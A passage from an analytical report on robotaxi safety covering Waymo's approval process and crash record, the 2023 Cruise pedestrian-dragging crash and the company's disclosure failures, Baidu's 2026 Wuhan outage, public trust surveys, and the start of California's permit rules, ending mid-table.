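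Moving the problem to a monitor can still help if the monitor is easier to test. Engineers can check a distance formula exhaustively, and they can test whether a radar detects a solid object without having to determine whether the object is a child or a statue. Some of that evidence remains valid when the team retrains the driving model, but the unchanged monitor may then block manoeuvres that the new model performs well. A developer who claims that a monitor improves safety should therefore run each new model with and without it in the same scenarios, and report the collisions, unnecessary interventions and journey times. SMIRK's published results come close to this comparison for a single component. They show that the monitor solved the problem it was designed for but made the car worse at detecting people.

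## Waymo's safety case and its road record

We can partly compare Waymo's safety case with what happens on real roads, because the company has published how it decides that new software is ready and which crashes its cars have had. No such comparison is possible for SMIRK and SimLingo, which drive only in simulators. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

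### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo first described its approval process in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). In April 2021 it told the US Department of Transportation that regulation should begin with developers certifying their own safety cases. Two years later, it explained how it was building its own.

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sorts hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards are built into the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing people too closely. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi service, and include a malicious stranger getting into the car. Engineers can often reduce one hazard in several ways. For example, if parked vans hide pedestrians, engineers can move a sensor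 or make the car slow down beside vans.

Waymo approves each release under its Safety Framework, a set of methods and decision rules. In its safety case, Waymo argues that anyone who applies the framework properly will approve only releases free of unreasonable risk. This approach suits a company that retrains its software often, because the main argument can stay the same while the test results change. But a mistake in the framework could affect every release.

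Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to a release:

| Criterion | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety, verification and validation, risk management (three criteria) | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards, tested each requirement and dealt with the remaining risks |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm would follow |
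| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts started by other road users, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, compared with target rates |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios, and violations per mile or successes per encounter |
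| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Field safety | Problems found in service, including any that call for suspending it |

The reference driver models an unimpaired person who is watching the conflict. It serves the same purpose as the careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157 and is a harder standard to meet than the average motorist. To predict collision risk, Waymo combines real crashes with near misses that it replays in simulation to see how they might have ended.

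The people responsible for each method report on the release to a committee of senior leaders, which recommends whether to approve it. A Safety Board then decides. The Board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them for a release that narrowly misses them. Failing one criterion does not automatically block a release, so the Board weighs all twelve together, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

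The Board also decides how far and how fast to deploy. Suppose an update has a fault that appears once every 200,000 miles on average. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would encounter it about 20 times in the first week. If only 5% of the fleet received the update, the fault would appear about once. The smaller rollout limits the harm, but there is a 37% chance that the fault would not appear at all that week. The Board can therefore extend the rollout in stages, cap the mileage, or keep a new release out of conditions such as dense fog.

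### Who has checked the safety case

Waymo has published its criteria without the targets. For example, it discloses that it counts traffic violations but not how many it tolerates. Favarò and colleagues describe their 2023 paper as "a methods paper, not a results paper", and in 2025 they argued that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness.

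The specialists who write Waymo's safety case are separate from the people who run the framework. Experts in each method correct the description of it, and another reviewer looks for bias. All the reviewers are internal, as UL 4600 allows. The separation should reduce confirmation bias, but it doesn't give the public an outside opinion on whether the argument is sound.

Waymo cites an independent audit which found that its remote assistance programme conforms to industry best practice. Staff in this programme give cars information in ambiguous situations. The audit is useful evidence about one support function, but it can't show that the driving software recognises a closed lane. Journal reviewers have also examined Waymo's crash studies, but those studies measure the results of its approval process and don't test the reasoning behind it.

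### Comparing the crashes with human ones

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared crash rates over 56.7 million rider-only miles with those of human drivers. They took Waymo's crashes from its mandatory reports to NHTSA and built the human benchmark from police crash records and state mileage data. They counted every Waymo crash that met their definitions, regardless of fault, and sorted them into eleven types.

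Most of the work was making the two sets of data comparable. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates. Kusano and colleagues also weighted it by where Waymo's cars actually drive. For example, if human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet drives 70% of its miles in the centre, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. The adjustment makes the fleet look better than a citywide average would, but it is justified because the fleet drives more of its miles where human drivers crash more often.

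They also had to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if their rate were calculated as one crash per 200 miles.

The last adjustment accounts for crashes by human drivers that police have no record of. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the true number is 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times the recorded one. The study applies this correction to the benchmark for injuries but not to the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

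*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a separate study of driverless crashes, found that the largest reduction in the 56.7-million-mile data was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to its record up to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo reports. The intervals are approximate because they account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the human crash rate as exact.

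| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, so the remaining doubts are about the data. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and leaves out cases where it hasn't obtained one. Counting three more serious-injury crashes would cut the reduction from 95% to 90%.

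The size of the reduction also depends on the city. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, so most of the gap comes from the human benchmarks of 6.71 and 2.49. San Francisco's streets may be that much more dangerous, but Waymo concedes that the share of unreported crashes may differ from place to place. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. It compares Waymo's cars with today's traffic, which is an easier standard to meet than the British act's careful driver.

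The totals also combine many software releases. In its first 71.1 million miles, the fleet was in 34 crashes with an airbag deployment, or 0.48 per million miles. In the next 200 million miles, it was in about 46, or 0.23 per million. The software may have improved, or the fleet may have moved to easier streets. Either way, an average over several years is weak evidence of how safe the latest release is.

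### Insurance claims and outside analyses

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, warn of what they call a risk subsidy. A new car with good automatic brakes may be safer than the average old car even if its automated driver is worse than a human would be in the same vehicle. A fair comparison would therefore use human drivers in new cars.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo made such a comparison using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results: Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that drivers of newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims than average (1 − 12/14) and 20% fewer injury claims (1 − 8/10).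 Newer vehicles therefore explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. The study is a useful check because liability claims depend on who was responsible, but it isn't independent because Waymo took part.

Researchers outside the company have had less data. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared the crash rates of robotaxis and human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, using reports to state and federal agencies and human ride-hailing data. Over about a million driverless miles, Waymo crashed less often per mile than the human drivers. Cruise, a competitor, crashed considerably more often by the same measure, so the method doesn't simply favour robotaxis. A million miles is too few to learn much about serious crashes.

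*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the share of crashes belonging to each type, which doesn't require mileage data. If one type declines faster than crashes overall, its share falls. The study covers driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024 from all developers that report to NHTSA, and its findings agree with Waymo's on intersections and single-vehicle crashes. In the latest Waymo data, vehicle-to-vehicle crashes at intersections make up about 39% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but 8% of Waymo's. The share for front-to-rear crashes rises from 17% to 48%. Shares alone can't show whether a fleet is safe, because a dangerous fleet could have the same mix.

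### What the record says about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test whether its cars reduce deaths, and it counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the mileage formula requires 272 million miles without a death, almost exactly the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. But if one of the three most serious crashes was fatal, the upper limit on Waymo's fatality rate would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.

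A large reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, since many of the same errors cause both. Waymo's engineers have also simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Their software avoided all the crashes when it took the place of the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is good evidence that the software doesn't repeat common human mistakes, such as speeding. The simulations can't show whether a robotaxi might cause deaths in some new way, because they include only crashes that people had.

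### School buses, roadworks and emergency crews

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Stillman's July 2026 Bloomberg report, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. A car that illegally passes a bus and hits nobody doesn't appear in crash statistics. If one illegal pass in 10,000 injured a child, a fleet that made 100 of them a year would cause an average of one injury per century. Waymo argues that its low crash rates show its cars can handle many of the situations human drivers face. That is a fair argument about situations that often lead to crashes, but illegally passing a school bus rarely leads to one.

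Developers can measure this failure directly by counting encounters with stopped buses. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to claim with 95% confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses. It could stage many of these encounters on a track or in simulation and repeat them before each release.

In 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars had driven through construction zones at speed. The Xiaomi crash in Anhui had also begun with a lane closed for roadworks. At 65 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 85 metres to stop, five times the distance it needs at 40 km/h. A system that recognises traffic cones early enough in a city may therefore recognise them too late on a freeway. Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways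 because the company has driven too few miles on them, so it does not show how safe Waymo's cars are there.

The suspension protected road workers on freeways immediately, without requiring a software fix first. Stillman doesn't report what Waymo changed in the code or whether its cars entered construction zones again after the recall.

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to all developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders (quoted in Mondaq, 2026). Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or cones. The letter named no company, so it doesn't show how often Waymo's cars were involved.

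NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and denied that these were rare edge cases. Safety engineers use that term when a system works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, which is the kind of hazard ISO 21448 covers. The agency set no performance standard. It asked developers to bring solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of July, and it threatened enforcement against any developer that failed to act.

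A bill introduced in Congress that summer would go further by letting authorities send a notice that closes an area to driverless vehicles for up to 72 hours. Operators would have two minutes to comply. Developers could meet this requirement by sending a map restriction to every car, whether or not the driving model has learned to recognise a fire hose. Until that restriction is sent, the first car to reach a fire would still need to recognise the scene by itself. The bill would also require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and order NHTSA to set minimum performance standards within two years.

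### Why a lower average may not be enough

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that an automated vehicle should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but that this alone doesn't make it acceptably safe. Its example is a hypothetical fleet that halves deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept shifting harm onto these children, especially if the maker could fix the fault at reasonable cost.

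Waymo's data are evidence against the most obvious kind of risk shift, from people in cars to people outside them. Its cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. But these categories are too broad to show whether smaller groups face more risk. Children at bus stops and workers in construction zones are too few to affect the pedestrian total much, and the crash data don't include patients whose ambulances arrive late. Measuring the risk to such groups requires counting the encounters that affect them.

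Koopman and Widen's other main argument is legal. Courts judge drivers by what they did in the case at hand. As Koopman and Widen put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If a person who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian is negligent, they want the law to treat a computer driver that does so the same way and hold the manufacturer responsible. They think a manufacturer that finds a traffic law too strict should ask the government to change it. On this view, the software has to stop for a school bus even if the developer can show that passing it would have been harmless.

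They also don't want companies to excuse crashes by blaming others. A robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver without ever being at fault. Waymo's injury data show no such increase. Front-to-rear crashes were 48% below the benchmark, but this is a much smaller reduction than the 96% for crashes at intersections, so unexpected braking is still worth examining.

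Human drivers make their mistakes separately, but thousands of robotaxis run the same software, so one bad update, or a power cut that disables traffic lights, could cause many serious crashes in a day. A good average over 271 million miles offers limited reassurance about this risk, because future failures may be less scattered than past ones. Waymo's staged rollouts address the risk of a bad update but not that of a power cut.

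### What a delay would cost

The usual reply is that people also die during the wait for a better system. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing a system early, when it is only slightly safer than human drivers, could prevent more harm than waiting for a much safer one. Waymo's own record supports a similar argument on a small scale. In the first half of 2026 its cars drove about 3.9 million miles a week. At the reported rates, stopping the whole fleet would lead to about 12 more injury crashes a week, and roughly three a month would be serious.

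This estimate assumes that people would otherwise make the same trips by car. If some would take the train or stay home, the loss is smaller. Waymo's injury crash rate is 18% of the human rate, so its cars reduce injury crashes if more than 18 of every 100 miles they drive replace human-driven miles. That seems likely for a taxi service, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The argument from delay is strong against stopping every car until none makes a mistake, but much weaker against asking for a particular repair. Waymo could retain nearly all of the measured benefit by keeping its cars on city streets while it worked on the freeway problem. It could also route cars away from schools at the times when buses stop, though this would make journeys longer. Koopman and Widen would require both lower average harm and the correction of known patterns of harm, and a developer that can restrict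 its service this narrowly rarely has to choose between them.

### Whether the safety case anticipated the failures

Waymo's 2025 criteria cover all three kinds of failure, at least in outline. Stopping for school buses is a rule of the road, and the criterion for such rules includes success rates per encounter. Construction zones belong among the hazards that the company should analyse before it extends its service to freeways. Blocking a fire engine counts as impeding progress. Waymo's approval process nevertheless let through software that mishandled school buses and construction zones.

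Two explanations are plausible. Waymo may have set its targets too low, or its tests may have made the software look better than it was, for instance because they included too few unusual lane closures. The first would be an error in the Board's judgement and the second a flaw in the evidence, so they would need different fixes. An outside assessor with access to the targets and test results could tell which explanation is right, but the public can't because Waymo hasn't published either.

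The criterion on impeded progress measures delays to other vehicles, stranded cars and the expected contribution to crashes, but its published wording doesn't single out emergency vehicles. A robotaxi could therefore get the same score for delaying an ambulance by a minute as for delaying a delivery van by a minute. Koopman and Widen warned in 2024 that stopping isn't always safe and may block emergency crews. Waymo's internal targets should treat delays to emergency vehicles separately, if they don't already.

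After release, the process worked more as intended. Under field safety, Waymo can suspend part of its service, and it did so on freeways. That changed where the cars drive, but it doesn't show that their software improved. In its letter, NHTSA asked for solutions without prescribing any, and neither Stillman nor Mondaq describes a software change that followed. The agency now plans tests of specific driving behaviours and hopes to complete them before President Trump's term ends. If the tests include stopped school buses, closed lanes and emergency scenes, developers will have to show results on each, however good their average is.

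## The suspensions of Cruise and Apollo Go

Waymo suspended its freeway service in 2026 but kept driving in cities. Two other robotaxi operators lost far more after a single event. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its California permits in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped serving Wuhan in April 2026 after about a hundred of its cars halted in traffic on the same evening. China then reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi permits nationwide.

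### The crash in San Francisco

Cruise commissioned an outside review in two parts. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash. Koopman (2024) combines their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and advises readers to assume that both parts show Cruise in the best possible light, since the company wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public.

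On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and she ended up in the path of the Cruise car.

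| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.7 before | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the lane, with the car now at about 13.5 mph |
| 4.8 before | Her predicted path and the Nissan's are consistent with a collision, but the software doesn't consider one |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
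| 2.0 before | The software stops tracking her reliably |
| 0.78 before | She enters the car's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, with the car at 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 before | The software sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 after | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 after | The car starts to pull over |
| 8.8 after | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

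Exponent found that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Stopping from 18.4 mph (8.2 m/s) in 6.6 metres requires a deceleration of 8.2²/(2 × 6.6) = 5.1 m/s², which ordinary brakes can provide. A human driver reacting from that moment, with the 1.15-second reaction time in UN Regulation No. 157, would have hit her before the brakes took effect. But a driver who reacted when the Nissan struck her would have been braking 1.75 seconds before the impact, about 14 metres away, and would have needed about 5 metres to stop. Cruise employees called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the software to track her through the first collision. Exponent accepted that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved.

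The software had no way to represent a collision between two other road users, so it didn't treat the Nissan's impact as a danger. It also dropped the woman from its model of the scene when it lost track of her, much as Uber's software had lost Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions in 2018. The Cruise car finally braked for an unidentified object in its lane.

After the impact, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, partly because the car's own body hid the woman from its lidar. It then began to pull over, as its designers had intended after such a crash, to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't identify them as part of a person. The car stopped early only because a front wheel spun against her body, which the software treated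 as a loss of traction. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Exponent found no fault in the hardware or software, so Koopman treats the crash as a case of functional insufficiency under ISO 21448.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. In a follow-up article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for the staff's confirmation before it moved. He suspects that Cruise's designers wanted cars out of the way quickly after a crash because the press and the city had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking streets.

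### What Cruise told the authorities

By the time Cruise met regulators on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging. City officials saw the full video that day and discussed the dragging with the company. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, says that Cruise didn't mention the dragging. Cruise said a poor internet connection kept the DMV from seeing the whole video, but its staff also didn't raise the subject. Journalists saw a version that ended at the moment of impact.

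NHTSA reportedly received the full video, but Cruise didn't discuss the dragging when they met. Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports, one due a day after the crash and the other ten days after. A paralegal drafted the first report with little oversight, but the deputy general counsel and the communications director both approved a draft that omitted the dragging.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video in mid-October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. On 2 November Cruise finally described the dragging to NHTSA and recalled 950 vehicles to update their collision detection software, so that a car would stay still after such a crash. The chief executive resigned, ten employees involved in briefing regulators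 left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%.

The following year, Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the state commission that licenses paid rides, $1.5 million to NHTSA for incomplete reports, and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

### Why Cruise didn't recover

Cruise's cars kept driving for three weeks after the crash, so the crash alone didn't cause the suspension. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a proverbial self-inflicted wound", and Koopman agrees that concealment was arguably the main reason for the shutdown. But the DMV's order also cited the safety of the cars, and the agency had already asked Cruise to scale back its operations in August, after a robotaxi collided with a fire engine. If Cruise had been open on 3 October, it might still have been suspended, but it would have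 been negotiating over a software repair, which it delivered within a month, rather than over the credibility of its reports.

The final decision had more to do with money. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016, so fines of about $2.1 million hardly mattered. It cited growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand the business. The suspension had made both problems worse by cutting off Cruise's revenue in California while Waymo continued to grow. Even so, General Motors kept paying for 14 months after the crash, and a more patient parent company could have continued. Uber had also resumed testing within nine months of a fatal crash, but agreed to sell its self-driving unit two years later.

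### The outage in Wuhan

Wuhan's police began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars blocking the roads at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, while a later Chinese account puts the number at 80 to 100. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides.

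The police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis. Passengers could open the doors, but some were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online.

Some passengers got help much faster than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) cites a passenger who reached an agent through the emergency button in a little over ten seconds and then got out. In 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger says that the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and that he had to phone customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

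The police blamed a "system failure", and on 2 April a city transport official promised to publish the findings of an investigation. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the detailed cause or its repairs. The most specific explanation comes from *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an unofficial account on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. According to this account, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal-risk strategy that stopped them where they were. That would explain why so many cars stopped at once, but neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed it.

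### China's halt on new permits

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Later that month, three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their safety oversight. The national halt on new permits is less certain, because the main evidence is a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, carried in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The sources said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and the ministries did not comment (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*).

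Even if the report is correct, the halt stopped the industry's growth but not its existing services. Pony AI and WeRide, two of Baidu's competitors, said in April that their robotaxis were operating normally.

Bloomberg's sources said in July that permits were gradually resuming after an industry-wide review ended in late June (The Straits Times, *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze*, 2026). The driving-software company Momenta announced on 21 July that it had secured approval for road tests in Shenzhen, which supports their account (Gasgoo, *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License*, 2026). The halt therefore lasted about three months, at least in Shenzhen.

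Wuhan residents began seeing Apollo Go cars on the streets again in early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, people could reportedly book rides in three districts. FintecDaily describes a limited restart away from the busiest central areas, with long waits in one district. Apollo Go kept expanding abroad. On 20 August, Baidu (2026) announced that people in Dubai could book its cars through Uber.

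Chinese regulators had already frozen permits for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. A freeze can therefore serve to calm the public as well as to protect safety. Without the findings of the 2026 review, outsiders can't tell whether it made any company change its software.

### Trust before and after a crash

The American motoring organisation AAA regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who said yes fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December. It rose to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and *AAA Survey* (AASHTO Journal) reports that it was still 71% in early 2019.

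A rise of ten points in four months is too large to be sampling error alone, and the timing fits the Uber crash. But a Tesla using Autopilot was also in a fatal crash that March, and the survey doesn't distinguish the effects of the two crashes.

The series shows no such rise after the Cruise crash. *AAA: Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (Carey) reports that 66% of 1,010 respondents were afraid in January 2024, three months after the crash. The figure had been 68% a year earlier. The margin of error in 2024 was 4.1 points, and if the earlier survey was about as precise, the margin for the difference is √(4.1² + 4.1²) = 5.8 points. The true change could have been anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4, so the surveys may have missed a small effect of the crash.

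The larger jump came before the Cruise crash. CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports a rise from 55% to 68% in the year before January 2023. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the figure had fallen to about 60% by January 2025.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), a separate survey with about 1,800 to 2,200 respondents a year, found that trust in level 4 and 5 automation declined over the period and that people became less comfortable with the idea of robotaxis. Trust in level 2 driver assistance rose.

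The Foundation also surveyed 316 drivers twice, first in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. More than half of those who had first preferred level 4 or 5 later chose a lower level. That figure overstates the overall shift, because someone who starts at level 5 can only move down, and about half of those who had wanted the least automation moved up. The Foundation's percentages imply that about 35% of all 316 drivers moved to a lower level and 23% to a higher one. The Foundation suggests that news of robotaxi incidents may have contributed, but it didn't test this. To measure the effect of a crash, researchers would have to question the same people shortly before and after it, preferably alongside others who hadn't heard about it.

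People who have ridden in a robotaxi view driverless cars much more favourably than those who haven't. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (February 2026) found that 71% of 5,119 American adults would be uncomfortable in one. Among the few who had already ridden in one, 40% would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of the rest. Some of this gap is probably because people who already trusted the technology were more likely to try it. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports a survey by the market researcher Cox Automotive in which 83% of riders said their opinion had improved after a ride. This is better evidence that rides change minds, although it relies on people's memory of their earlier views.

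Stricter rules might also reassure people. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. However, the group campaigns for such requirements, and answers to a hypothetical question may not predict how people would react to a real rule.

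### What earlier tests could have caught

Engineers could have identified the risk of dragging someone without foreseeing the exact events in San Francisco, which few would have done. A safety case for the pull-over manoeuvre would have to claim that nobody is under or beside the car when it starts to move. An obvious defeater is that the software may misjudge what kind of collision has just happened, and engineers can calculate the sensors' blind areas around the car from its geometry. A track test with a dummy under the bumper could have shown that the car drove off. An assessor who raised this defeater would probably have prevented the dragging, but not the first impact, because preventing that depended on predicting how two other road users would behave.

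Better safety assurance for the car wouldn't have made Cruise honest. A regulator could instead require companies to automatically send it the full recording of every injury crash, so that no employee decides whether to disclose the worst part. A safety management system could also require a company to take its fleet off the road after a severe injury until someone has reviewed the recording. Cruise's chief executive decided to keep the fleet running because he considered the event extremely rare.

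If lost communications did cause the outage in Wuhan, Baidu could have found the weakness by disconnecting test cars from the cloud at various places, including the middle lane of a ring road. More driving would have been a poor substitute. If a fleet of 100 cars went a year without a cloud failure, the company could claim with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than three times a year, by the rule of three. Adding 900 cars would produce ten times as many miles but still only one year's experience of the cloud platform.

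Crash rates and breakdown rates per car can also hide how bad a shared failure would be. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, each car breaks down once every 100 days. If the breakdowns are unrelated, about one car stops each day, and a single crew can clear it in half an hour. If a shared fault causes them all, the rate per car is the same, but all 100 cars stop together, and five crews need ten hours to clear them. Baidu reports one airbag deployment for every 14.4 million driverless kilometres up to the end of June 2026, but what happened in Wuhan can't be inferred from that figure. A safety case for a fleet therefore has to cover everything the cars share, including software updates, maps, mobile networks and remote staff.

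City infrastructure also belongs on that list. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) describes the outage as similar to Wuhan's but less dramatic.

The two suspensions also show why a good fallback is hard to specify, since Cruise's car should have stayed still and many of Apollo Go's stopped cars should have moved. Koopman's remedy for Cruise, waiting for remote confirmation, would leave a car stuck if its connection had failed. A workable rule has to depend on the situation. After hitting something that might be a person, the car should remain still and call for help, even if it blocks the road. If it has only lost its connection and its sensors still work, it should drive itself to a safer place.

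China has drafted a mandatory national standard that would require something close to this second behaviour. According to 凤凰网, the version completed on 16 June requires a driving system to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance by itself. China was already working on national rules before the Wuhan outage, but the outage may have influenced this clause. A developer would have to build and test enough decision-making in the car for it to finish a manoeuvre alone.

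Disconnecting a few test cars costs far less than four months without service in Wuhan, where Baidu runs its largest driverless operation in China. A developer has to choose among hundreds of possible tests without knowing in advance which will matter, but a lost connection is among the first failures anyone would expect in a car that relies on the cloud. Testing the whole fleet is harder. If 100 cars lose their connection on the same ring road and all head for the nearest exit or lay-by, there may not be room for them, and a test with one car wouldn't reveal that problem.

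## California, Texas and the US federal government

California requires a developer to describe its safety case before it can offer a commercial driverless service. Texas asks for a declaration that its vehicles meet a short list of conditions, and the US federal government requires no safety case. Comparing the three gives a rough idea of whether stricter entry rules delay driverless services and whether they change what developers build.

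### California's three stages

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a developer first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies for commercial deployment. The rules also ended the state's ban on automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which had kept out driverless trucks.

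The first two stages and major changes to a deployment permit have minimum mileages. The figures below for low-speed vehicles and permit changes come from the California DMV's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of the deployment rules.

| Type of vehicle | Miles with a safety driver | Driverless test miles | Further test miles to change a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
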